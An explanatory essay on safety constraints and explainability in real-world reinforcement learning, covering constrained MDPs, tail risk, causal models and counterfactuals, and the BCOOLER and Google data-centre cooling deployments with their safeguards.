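# Safety constraints and explainability in real-world reinforcement learning: the role of causal reasoning

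## Reinforcement learning, safety limits, explanations and causal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards how to choose actions over time. Its best-known successes come from games and simulators, where mistakes do no harm. An agent that runs a cooling plant or advises on a patient's treatment must also stay within safety limits, such as a maximum temperature, and the people responsible for it want an explanation of what it does. One proposal for meeting both demands is to use a causal model, a description of a system that can be used to predict what would happen if some part of it changed. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) surveyed this work in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* and listed safety and explainability among its aims, along with learning from less data and transferring knowledge between tasks.

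A controller for the fan in a small server room illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. Every hour, the controller reads the room's temperature and the servers' load, then sets the fan to low or high. The two readings are the *state*, the fan setting is the *action*, and the *reward* is the negative of the electricity used that hour, so using less power gives more reward. Everything outside the controller is the *environment*, which produces the next state, partly by chance. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into a fan setting. Learning means adjusting π to raise the expected *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward function and γ together form a *Markov decision process*, the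 standard model of the field. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state.

The controller can learn online, from the effects of its own settings, or offline, from an old thermostat's log. Anyone who wants to know how well the new policy would perform before it controls the fan has to estimate this from the log, which is called off-policy evaluation.

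If the reward were only for saving electricity, the controller would learn to leave the fan on low and let the servers overheat. An engineer could subtract a penalty for heat, but would then have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a ruined server is worth. A safety limit, or constraint, avoids this trade-off because the agent must satisfy it whatever the reward. Here, the constraint is that the room must stay at or below 27°C.

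### Why safety and explanation are wanted together

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), a paper from Google Brain and DeepMind, attributes the slow spread of reinforcement learning outside simulators to nine challenges. An agent often has to start from another controller's logs, then learn on the live system from few samples. States and actions are numerous and continuous, and parts of the system are hidden or change with wear. The reward is poorly specified or combines conflicting goals, sensors and actuators lag, and the agent must respond in real time. The other two challenges are safety constraints that the agent should never, or at least rarely, violate, and system operators who want explainable policies.

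Explaining a policy to the operator can help keep it safe, because the operator may know limits that the data don't show. Real plants rarely have good simulators, so the agent has to explore on the equipment itself, and safety matters during learning as well as afterwards. Yet Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed that violations seldom appear in a system's logs, and that operators often take the limits for granted and never write them down. Suppose the fan's bearing wears out if it runs on high for more than six hours. The old thermostat never ran it that long, so the limit doesn't show up in the log. A new policy that cools the room all night on cheap electricity would exceed the limit, and the operator can object only after learning that the policy does this. The 2019 paper concludes similarly that engineers need the plant's experts to formulate the constraints, and must explain the agent's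 actions well enough for those experts to trust it with the plant.

Research has treated safety and explainability unequally. For safety, the 2019 paper proposed counting violations of each constraint separately. For explainability, it proposed asking people, such as crowd workers in comparative experiments, how well they understood the policy's intent. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) then gave every challenge except explainability a formal definition and a set of test environments.

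### Limits on the average, on the odds and on every run

The standard way to write a safety limit into the model is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a *cost* to the reward. For the server room, let the cost of a day be the number of minutes the room spends above 27°C. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

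where d is the budget, say 25 minutes a day. With several limits there are several costs, each with its own budget, and a designer may also discount the cost or average it over time.

This form is popular because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an expected sum of costs has the same mathematical form as an expected sum of rewards, so existing methods for rewards also work for costs. A common method replaces the constrained problem with one that maximizes R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). The multiplier λ weights the cost, and the algorithm raises it while the measured average cost exceeds d.

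An average can hide a great deal. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. In the server room, that is a fan controller which keeps the room cool on nine days out of ten and lets it overheat for 100 minutes on the tenth. Its mean is 10 minutes a day, comfortably inside the budget of 25. Other limits that an operator might have had in mind give other verdicts:

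| Limit | Value for this policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at most 25 minutes a day | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Mean of at most 25 minutes over the worst tenth of days | 100 minutes | No |
| At most a 5% chance that a day has any overheating | 10% | No |
| Never above 27°C | 100 minutes on one day in ten | No |

The Lagrange multiplier λ does not protect against unusually bad outcomes, because it responds only to the mean. Two policies with the same average get the same λ even if their worst outcomes are very different.

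A limit on the probability of overheating also doesn't guarantee a limit on the average number of overheated minutes. A controller that fails on three days in a hundred, but then leaves the room hot for all 1,440 minutes, satisfies the 5% limit and has a mean of 43 minutes a day. Wachi and colleagues show that a tight enough limit on the average does guarantee a limit on the probability, because the probability of at least one overheated minute can never exceed the expected number of such minutes. For the fan, guaranteeing the 5% limit this way would require a mean of at most 0.05 minutes a day, one five-hundredth of the original budget. This stricter rule would also exclude many policies that meet the 5% limit.

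Some recent methods therefore limit the probability of a violation directly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended a training method to handle limits such as colliding in at most a given share of episodes. They proved that, with high probability, any violation during training stays within a margin set by the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs per update. They also moved policies straight from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the drone flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the practical version does not meet every assumption of the proof.

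In this literature, a safety guarantee that holds "with high probability" can still allow a single run to exceed the limit. For example, the theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy used during learning meets a limit on expected cost, which is an average over possible runs.

Experiments show that an algorithm can keep its mean cost within budget while its worst episodes far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. On the one task that all five shared, only constrained policy optimization, a widely used method, kept its mean cost within budget, at 19. The cost of its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it had nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. Tightening the constraint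 on this kind of task drove the return towards zero before the worst episodes came within budget. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept a good return. The difference seems to lie in how common it is for an episode to be safe and also complete the task, since an algorithm can learn to produce such episodes where they are common.

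Some limits must hold every time, not just on average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. A car that manages this only on average will sometimes stop on the road. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) studied limits of this kind, which must hold with probability one. In their smallest example, an agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If four units of damage are allowed, the best plan is to go left four times and then right. A policy based only on the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same each time. If it went left with probability 0.8, it would average four units of damage but exceed four in about a third of episodes. Adding the amount of damage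 still allowed to the state solves this problem. A fan controller with a hard cap of 25 minutes would likewise have to track how many minutes it had left.

A related difficulty is that the standard guarantee covers only the expected cost calculated at the start of the run, as Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A policy that looks acceptable at midnight may reach a state at noon from which the expected overheating is far too high, because cool nights offset it in the average. They instead require the expected future cost to stay within bounds after every history the policy can reach. This again calls for memory, because finding even a nearly best policy among those that ignore history is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known), whereas an efficient algorithm exists if the policy may depend on the past.

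Stricter limits reduce the reward an agent can obtain, and Wachi and colleagues advise choosing the form of the limit by the level of safety the application needs. They also distinguish algorithms that aim to be safe only after training from those that guarantee safety during training too. Most methods that limit an average are in the first group. Offline learning avoids danger during training because the agent does not act on the real system, but the resulting policy must still be safe when it starts controlling the fan.

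### What an explanation explains, and to whom

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain: a single action in a given situation, a particular sequence of events, or the policy as a whole. For the fan, these would be why it went to high at three o'clock, why Tuesday afternoon went as it did, and how the controller behaves in general. Explaining an outcome, such as why the room overheated on Tuesday, has to cover more than explaining an action, because the action depends only on the policy and its inputs, while the overheating also depends on the servers, the air and the door.

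People want explanations for different reasons. The operator on shift has to decide whether to override the controller, and an engineer needs to find the cause of a fault. A customer whose website went down wants to know whether the outage could have been avoided, as a patient would after a failed treatment. A regulator wants to know whether the safety limit holds across all the rooms a company runs. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give a medical example, a doctor who works alongside the policy and needs to understand its long-term aim before choosing a strategy.

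An explanation can satisfy any of these people and still be wrong. A *persuasive* explanation convinces its audience, whether or not it is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the decision. This is a risk in one large family of methods that Saulières describes, in which engineers train a readable model, often a decision tree, to imitate an opaque neural network. Suppose the tree's rule for the fan is "high when the room is above 25°C", and this matches the network's choices on 98 days out of 100. The operator finds the rule sensible, but the network may actually be responding to the server load, which rises in the afternoon along with the temperature. If so, the tree and the network will choose different settings on a cold day with heavy load, and the operator will have learned the wrong rule.

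Agreement on past data cannot show which interpretation is right. To find out, an engineer has to hold the temperature input fixed, change the load input and see whether the fan setting changes. This problem doesn't arise if the readable model itself controls the fan, because the explanation is then the policy. Asking people how well they understood an explanation, as the 2019 paper suggested, measures comprehension but doesn't test whether the explanation matches the policy.

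### Causal models and three kinds of question

Changing one thing while holding the rest fixed is what a structural causal model describes. It has four parts: the variables of interest, the outside influences or *noise* that nobody records, one equation for each variable of interest that gives its value from its causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. For one hour in the server room, let T be the temperature now and T′ the temperature an hour later. Let L be the degrees of heat that the servers add, 1 under light load and 3 under heavy load, and A the degrees that the fan removes, 1 on low and 3 on high. A simple model is

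T′ = T + L − A + U,

where U is noise that averages zero, such as draughts and opened doors. The fan setting has an equation too. Under the old thermostat it gives A from T and L.

The *causal graph* omits the equations and has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Here, arrows run from T and L to A, and from T, L and A to T′. Engineers can often draw the graph even when they could not write the equations. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a dashed, two-headed arrow to join two variables that share an unrecorded influence. If that influence affects both the action and the outcome, it is a *hidden confounder* and makes their correlation misleading. For example, a technician might turn up the fan whenever a door is open and record neither fact.

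The model supports questions on three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing concerns which things occur together. In the logged hours with the fan on high, the room was probably rather warm an hour later, because the thermostat chose high when the room was hot and the servers were busy. This association does not show that the fan heats the room.

Doing concerns what happens if someone sets the fan. This is an *intervention*, written do(A = 3) for the high setting. To compute its effect, one replaces the equation for A with A = 3 and leaves every other equation alone. At any given temperature and load, the high setting then leaves the room two degrees cooler than the low one. An intervention can also replace the equation with a rule instead of a constant, as when a new policy takes control of the fan. Finding the expected cost C(π) in a constrained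 Markov decision process is therefore a question about doing. An agent that learns online sets the fan itself, so its data come from interventions. An offline learner has only the thermostat's log, which is data about seeing, and needs a causal assumption to estimate C(π) from it. In this room the assumption is mild, since the log records both variables the thermostat responded to.

Imagining concerns a particular past case. On Tuesday at two o'clock, the room was at 26°C under heavy load. The controller chose the low setting, and an hour later the room was at 30°C. Would it have stayed within the 27°C limit on the high setting? Such a question is a *counterfactual*, and answering it with the model takes three steps.

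1. Infer the noise. The equation gives 30 = 26 + 3 − 1 + U, so U was 2. Something unusual, perhaps an open door, added two degrees that afternoon.
2. Change the action. Replace A = 1 with A = 3.
3. Recompute with the same noise: 26 + 3 − 3 + 2 = 28.

The room would still have overheated, but by one degree instead of three. The answer to the doing question is that, with the room at 26°C and a heavy load, the high setting leads on average to 26°C, safely inside the limit. An engineer deciding how to set the fan next time needs that average, while a customer asking whether the controller's choice caused Tuesday's breach needs the counterfactual, which takes the open door into account. Deng and colleagues draw the counterfactual as two copies of the causal graph, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, linked by shared noise.

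"Counterfactual" also has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. According to Saulières, much of the literature on explaining agents uses "counterfactual explanation" for one that identifies which part of the input would have to change for the agent to choose differently. "At 27°C the controller would have chosen high" is one example. It describes the policy, and one can check it by giving the controller a different reading. We need the equation for T′ to work out whether the room would then have stayed cool. Nobody can rerun Tuesday to check that result, and a different equation may fit the same records but give another answer.

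## When a learning agent needs a causal model

An agent that learns online gathers its data by acting. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that such an agent can usually do without a causal model, because the conditional probabilities it estimates from its own experience already measure the effects of its actions. They expect causal models to matter most in offline learning, where the data come from someone else's decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues hold that every standard reinforcement learning task rests on a causal model, whether or not anyone writes it down.

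### A limit that approves the wrong policy

Half of the hospital's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill. The doctors can judge severity at the bedside but do not record it, so a program that learns from the records has no access to it.

| | Share the doctors treat | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Mild cases | 20% | 10% | 20% |

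Treatment lowers the death rate among both severe and mild patients, yet in the records it seems to do harm. Of 100 patients, the doctors treat 50 (40 severe and 10 mild), and 21 of those 50 die, or 42%. Of the 50 untreated patients (10 severe and 40 mild), 15 die, or 30%. If the hospital treated everyone, 30% would die, compared with 45% if it treated no one.

Now suppose the hospital accepts only policies under which at most 35% of patients die. Based on the records, it would estimate a death rate of 30% for never treating and 42% for always treating, so it would accept the first policy and reject the second. In reality, always treating meets the limit and never treating exceeds it by ten percentage points. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the error, because it is not due to chance.

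da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, express the difference in two formulas. With s for what the learner observes, a for the action, R for the reward and u for the hidden variable, here severity, they are

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s).

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. The upper one weights each severity level by its frequency among treated patients, 80% of whom are severe cases, while the lower one uses its frequency among all patients, 50% of whom are severe cases. If the doctors had recorded severity, anyone could compute the lower sum from the records. Schulte and Poupart point out that an offline learner usually lacks the variable needed for such a correction.

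Without data on severity, the records only narrow each policy's death rate to a range. Of the 100 patients, 21 died under treatment and 29 survived it, but nobody knows how many of the other 50 would have died if treated. The death rate could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 71% if every patient were treated and, by the same reasoning, from 15% to 65% if none were. The effect of treatment is not identifiable from these records, and because the 35% limit falls inside both ranges, they cannot show whether either policy is safe.

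### Why an agent's own actions are different

If the program assigns the treatment itself by tossing a coin, still without seeing severity, about half of the patients in both the treated and untreated groups are severe cases. It then calculates death rates of 30% with treatment and 45% without, which are correct.

The general argument of Schulte and Poupart has five steps.

1. Rewards and next states come after an action, so they cannot have caused it.
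2. If an action and a later outcome still go together once the learner's observations are held fixed, then either the action affects the outcome or a hidden confounder affects both.
3. An agent that learns online chooses its actions from its own observations, from beliefs it has formed out of earlier ones, and perhaps from a random number that makes it explore.
4. The agent has access to all those observations, and the random number affects nothing except the action. There is no room left for a hidden confounder.
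5. The probability of an outcome given the observations and action a is therefore the same as its probability given the observations and do(a).

The last step holds because an intervention deletes the arrows that run into the action in the causal graph, and deleting them changes nothing if the learner already holds the action's causes fixed. The equality also holds for expected returns and costs, because the agent computes them from the one-step probabilities. An online agent can therefore estimate, without a causal model, whether it meets a limit on average cost.

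The argument depends mostly on the third step. People often don't know what influences their choices. One example in this literature is a gambler whose bets depend on how drunk he is. Schulte and Poupart reply that a program's interface defines its inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from it. This is convincing for the program alone, but less so for a program in a building with people. If a technician overrides the fan controller whenever a door is open, and the controller learns from the setting actually in force, the open door is a hidden confounder even though the learning is online.

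The agent is protected because the policy that gathered the data and the policy being learned use the same observations. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), the retitled journal version of the argument, puts this condition first. The key factor is whether the learner receives every observation the data-gathering policy used, and so could carry out that policy itself. Online exploration meets the condition, and so does some offline learning. For example, the Go program AlphaGo began by learning from a record of masters' games, in which both players could see the whole board. The old thermostat's log also meets the condition, but the hospital's records do not.

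Two people watching the same events can differ in whether they need a causal model, because one knows something the other doesn't. In a hockey example from the 2024 paper, a player shoots only when he is fit and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unfit. The player and the goalkeeper each have a one-half probability of being fit. A coach who cannot see the player's fitness notices that half of all shots from close range go in. If the coach ordered a close player to shoot, however, the chance of scoring would be a quarter, because the player might be unfit. The player knows whether he is fit, and when he is, his chance of scoring from close range is one half whether he chooses to shoot or is ordered to.

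### "What if" and hindsight

Of the two kinds of counterfactual question, online learning can answer "what if" questions but not hindsight questions. Both concern how a different action would have turned out in the same situation, but only hindsight questions take into account the outcome that actually followed.

Of the patients whom the doctors left untreated, 18% would have died if treated, because most were mild cases. Neither the 42% nor the 30% in the records gives this figure. When the program assigns treatment by coin flip, treatment does not depend on severity, so the figure for untreated patients is 30%, the same as the death rate among the treated. Schulte and Poupart prove that this holds generally under the same-observation condition. Their result covers the question an agent must answer to improve its policy, which is whether another action would do better in the current situation.

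However large the coin-toss trial, it cannot establish whether treatment would have saved a particular patient who went untreated and died, because it yields only the two death rates, 30% with treatment and 45% without. If treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, then out of every 100 patients it saves 15 of the 45 who would die without it, and the chance that it would have saved her was one in three. But the same rates would arise if treatment saved all 45 and killed 30 of the other 55, in which case it would certainly have saved her. Choosing between these answers requires assumptions about how treatment works in individual patients, and a structural causal model states such assumptions.

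Later evidence can also make an answer more certain. Suppose the fit hockey player passes, and his team scores a moment later. The goal shows that the goalkeeper was unfit, so an earlier shot would certainly have gone in, although beforehand it had only a one-half chance of scoring. The question about Tuesday's overheating in the server room was of this kind. Even an online agent therefore needs a causal model to explain whether a different action would have prevented a particular breach.

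### The argument that every task assumes a causal model

Bareinboim and colleagues define a learning task by whether the agent watches or acts, what it assumes about the causal structure, which policies it may choose from, and what counts as reward. Under this definition, a standard off-policy learner watches and assumes there is no hidden confounder, while an online learner acts and assumes nothing about the causal structure beyond the order of events.

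A Markov decision process alone arguably leaves out something essential, because it doesn't specify whether its transition probabilities and rewards describe what happens when someone watches or when someone acts. In one example, a manager makes a yes-or-no stock decision every day, based partly on unrecorded information that also affects profit. Average profit in the records is 0.1 a day, whatever the stock level and the decision. In one causal model that fits these records exactly, the decision has no effect on profit, so no policy could do better. In another that fits equally well, matching the decision to the stock level earns 0.82 a day. Both models satisfy the Markov property, and collecting more of the same records cannot show which is correct.

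The two camps agree on online learning. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that hidden confounding disappears once the agent chooses actions by its own policy, and Schulte and Poupart state their theorem in terms of a causal model without requiring the agent to have one. The remaining difference is mostly about who needs the model. Whoever sets up the task needs causal knowledge of how the data arose. For an online agent, though, this knowledge is little more than that the agent chose the action and the outcome came later, which hardly requires a new framework.

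The wider framework is useful for tasks that fit neither mode. Bareinboim and colleagues list learning from records and then from trials, choosing which variables to act on, imitating an expert whose reward is unknown, and considering an agent's first intention before acting. In the hospital example, intentions are informative. Suppose there is enough medicine for only half of the patients. If it is given by coin toss, 37.5% of patients die. If it is given to those the doctors would have chosen, 36% die, because the doctors' choice reflects severity, which the program cannot observe.

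Combining records with trials is harder under a safety limit. One method that Schulte and Poupart describe computes ranges like the 21% to 71% above, then speeds up learning by letting the online agent explore optimistically, judging each policy by the best value in its range. An agent that must stay within a limit of 35% would have to judge by the worst value instead, and could not begin exploring because 71% exceeds the limit.

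### Partial observation, changed conditions and narrow logs

Hidden variables alone do not mislead an online agent. The coin-tossing program found the right death rates without data on severity. da Costa Cunha and colleagues separate a partially observable process, in which the agent lacks information but the effects of its actions are unambiguous, from one in which the hidden variable also influenced the recorded actions. An engineer can accidentally turn the first into the second. Suppose a fan controller responds to the load from an hour ago, but the engineer keeps only the current readings. The earlier load is then a hidden confounder for anyone who learns from those records, even though the controller used it. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a similar case in which the patient's condition is measured but the policies under study ignore it, and the assumption of no hidden confounder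 fails.

A change in conditions after deployment is a more serious problem for the claim that online agents can do without causal models, because the theorem applies to the environment that produced the data. If every patient is treated, the death rate rises from 30% to 42% when the share of severe patients rises from 50% to 80%, and it exceeds the limit once that share passes 62.5%. A program that has learned only the overall death rate cannot predict this increase, but one that has a separate rate for each level of severity can calculate it from the new share.

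*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent whose regret (its shortfall from the best achievable performance) stays within a bound across a large set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates the data. For an optimal agent, the approximation converges to the true model. This is good evidence that an agent needs causal knowledge to adapt widely, however it acquires that knowledge. The result does not imply that an engineer has to write the model down, or could read it out of the agent as an explanation.

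A causal model does not protect against every change either. da Costa Cunha and colleagues call a policy that relies only on causal predictors inherently robust, but this depends on causal mechanisms staying the same from one environment to another. If the infection became resistant to the drug, the death rates within each group would change, and the hospital's causal model would be wrong too. This problem arises constantly in settings with several agents, because each agent's environment includes others that may change their behaviour. Briglia's *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a doctoral project on when and why causal reasoning is necessary in those settings, which suggests that the question is still unsettled.

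Neither approach works without further assumptions on a log in which the actions hardly vary, such as one from a plant with fixed settings. A standard way to evaluate a new policy from old data is to reweight each recorded run. For each step, the analyst divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's probability, then multiplies the ratios from all the steps together. If the doctors gave a drug on one day in ten, then for a policy that gives it six days in a row, each matching record gets a weight of a million, and very few records will match. If they never gave it, the ratio is undefined. These problems arise even without a hidden confounder.

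da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that causal inference can estimate the value of an action "even if action a is rarely observed". The do-notation does define that value, but their own adjustment formula needs the average result of the action in each situation, which has to come from cases where someone took it. A causal graph cannot fill the gap. An equation can, as when the server-room model predicts the temperature for a fan setting that nobody has tried, but the prediction is then only as good as the equation.

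An online agent can try the missing actions itself, but only within its safety limit. If the hospital's program assigned treatment by a fair coin, 37.5% of patients would die during the trial, above the 35% limit. To stay within the limit, the program would have to treat at least two-thirds of its patients, but it cannot calculate that fraction until it has the trial's results.

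## Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

Cooling plants present both difficulties, because the existing controller hardly varies its settings and experiments on a live plant can overheat a building full of people or servers. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give an unusually frank account of dealing with these difficulties in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, built an agent named BCOOLER and let it run the cooling plants at two sites.

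These plants chill water to cool the air in the buildings. Most of the energy goes to chillers (refrigeration machines that cool the water), pumps, and cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors. Normally, hand-written rules determine which machines run and give each one a target, or setpoint, such as a water temperature. BCOOLER took over most of these decisions, while simpler controllers inside the machines kept working towards the setpoints.

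### Two live trials

The first site was a university, where the plant cools several buildings. The second was a commercial complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, and control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared the two controllers in hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the old rules at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex.

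These estimates don't depend on a model of the plant, because the researchers chose which controller ran each day. The old rules were also a strong baseline, since engineers had tuned them before the trials. However, the trials covered only part of the year. BCOOLER saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load, perhaps because a controller has few options when machines are running near full capacity. It might therefore save less over a hot summer.

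### Choosing settings every five minutes

BCOOLER reads 50 sensor values and chooses 12 settings, including each chiller's water temperature, the number of cooling towers in use and the flow through the pumps. Its reward is the negative of the energy used. It retrains daily on the data collected so far and repeats a four-step process every five minutes.

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the limits on its actions.
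2. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor will reach. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Their mean, μ, is the prediction, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how much they disagree.
3. It removes every combination for which μ + σ exceeds an upper limit u on a sensor. Lower limits work the same way in reverse.
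4. In 95% of decisions, it chooses the remaining combination with the lowest predicted power plus σ. In the other 5%, it explores by choosing at random, favouring combinations with low predicted power *minus* σ, which are uncertain but promising.

Suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), a limit that applied in the trials. The other figures in this example are hypothetical.

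| Candidate | Predicted peak temperature (μ ± σ) | μ + σ | Predicted power (μ ± σ) | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.2 ± 0.4°F | 43.6°F | 410 ± 10 kW | 420 kW |
| B | 44.1 ± 0.5°F | 44.6°F | 395 ± 8 kW | 403 kW |
| C | 44.5 ± 0.8°F | 45.3°F | 380 ± 12 kW | 392 kW |
| D | 44.3 ± 0.3°F | 44.6°F | 388 ± 25 kW | 413 kW |

The agent removes C, even though C has the lowest predicted power and a predicted peak half a degree under the limit. It then prefers B to D, because the networks' power predictions differ more for D. When exploring, it would favour D, whose power might be as low as 363 kW.

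This margin makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a candidate exactly at the edge of the filter would still break the limit about 16% of the time. But σ measures only how much the ten networks disagree, so an error they all share doesn't widen the margin. The filter is therefore weaker than a formal shield, which blocks every action not proven safe under a separate model.

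### Which limits the agent could guarantee

Working with Trane and the building managers, the researchers wrote down 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings. BCOOLER could guarantee the action limits, such as a maximum setpoint for a chiller, because it never proposes a setting outside them. Sensor readings also depend on the weather and on demand in the buildings, so it could not guarantee that they would stay within their limits. Some of the sensor limits were also complicated. One capped a temperature at a level that depended on several other readings and on values that managers could change.

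Small violations of the sensor limits were acceptable, so the researchers could in principle have subtracted a penalty for them from the reward. But they found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the plants. Choosing these values poses the same problem as deciding how many kilowatt-hours a ruined server is worth. Filtering avoids this problem because it requires only the limits.

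BCOOLER stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Luo and colleagues summarize this as saving energy while satisfying the constraints, although BCOOLER did not always satisfy them. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers and Trane then revised those limits.

Limits could also conflict. For example, one might require two pumps whenever two chillers are running, while another allows only one pump in cool weather. At some five-minute steps, the filters removed every action BCOOLER could take. The researchers traced the conflicting limits and corrected them with Trane. They found other unnecessary limits by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules, which sometimes called for actions forbidden to BCOOLER. Managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable,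 but they had never had to list every limit in advance.

Control returned automatically to the old rules when no action remained or when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff on either side could also switch it off if its recommendations worried them. Trane then had to turn it back on by hand. Throughout, the researchers let hand-written rules decide how many chillers to run. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

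### A model that ignored the actions

The researchers started with less than a year of data collected under the old rules, which had kept many settings constant. A network could therefore predict energy use well from the sensor readings alone, and the early networks often made no use of the settings.

This barely reduced their accuracy on the log, but it made them useless for control. A network that ignores the settings predicts the same power and temperatures for all 100,000 candidates. The filter then keeps either all of them or none, and any choice among them is arbitrary. The uncertainty margin doesn't help, because ten networks with the same fault can make nearly the same predictions. More data from the old rules would not have helped either, just as more records cannot show the effect of a drug that doctors never prescribe.

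To detect the problem, the researchers tested whether the network predicted the expected effects of actions. Experts told them, for instance, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To measure this effect, they compared the plant's power with one chiller and with two during hours with similar outdoor conditions. Two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW) but less at 800 tons. For the test, they took data from a recorded moment, changed only the number of chillers in the network's input, and compared the change in predicted energy with the expected change. In another test, they moved the chillers' setpoint half a degree up and down from 42°F. They averaged the network's errors on a few dozen such relationships into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new network.

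They then restricted the networks' inputs. For each predicted quantity, they started with the actions that directly affect it and added a handful of sensor readings. Water flow, for example, depends mainly on the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, whereas energy depends on almost every action. In all, they kept 50 of the 176 available readings. This sometimes reduced accuracy on recorded data, which they accepted in exchange for "the model's ability to understand the causal effect of actions".

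Even so, the networks failed to learn the effect of some high-power pumps. The researchers solved this by training only on data that BCOOLER had generated, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. They suspected that the fixed rules tied settings and readings together so closely that no network could separate their effects.

All of this relied on causal knowledge, though none of it used a causal graph or structural equations. Changing one setting while holding the rest fixed checks the network's prediction of an intervention's effect. Comparing one chiller with two under similar conditions is a manual version of the adjustment formula. Choosing the actions that directly affect a quantity is equivalent to drawing the arrows that point to it in a causal graph. The agent's own data also came from varied actions instead of fixed ones.

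An explicit causal graph might still have helped in choosing the inputs. Luo and colleagues preferred readings that they believed were not significant confounders, but leaving a real confounder out of the network does not remove the confounding. BCOOLER's own data do not eliminate this risk entirely, because a network that predicts one quantity may lack a reading that the agent used to choose its action.

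Also, the tests can find only the errors someone thought to look for. The trials were too short to try each repair separately, so the savings are evidence for the repairs as a group but don't show how much each one contributed.

### Google's data-centre controller and its safeguards

BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to one that Google already used. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how a system that had advised data-centre operators since 2016 came to control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predict how possible actions would affect energy use. Among the actions that satisfy its safety limits, the system picks the one with the lowest predicted use.

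Google built eight safeguards into the system. Before an action takes effect, the system discards options in which it has low confidence, and both the cloud software and the plant's local controller check the chosen action against their own limits. The system continuously monitors for violations, and the cloud and the plant maintain a constant connection. If a violation occurs, control switches automatically to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes. The old rules remain as a backup, and operators can override the system at any time.

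The local check doesn't depend on the neural networks, so it would stop a forbidden setting even if the networks had learned nothing about the effects of actions. But it might not stop a permitted setting that overheats the servers half an hour later, so the system also needs monitoring and a fallback.

Gamble and Gao report that energy efficiency gains rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. These figures are relative to the data centres' performance before AI control, so other changes over the period could have contributed. The BCOOLER trial found a smaller saving but gives stronger evidence for it, because it alternated days of BCOOLER control with days of conventional control.

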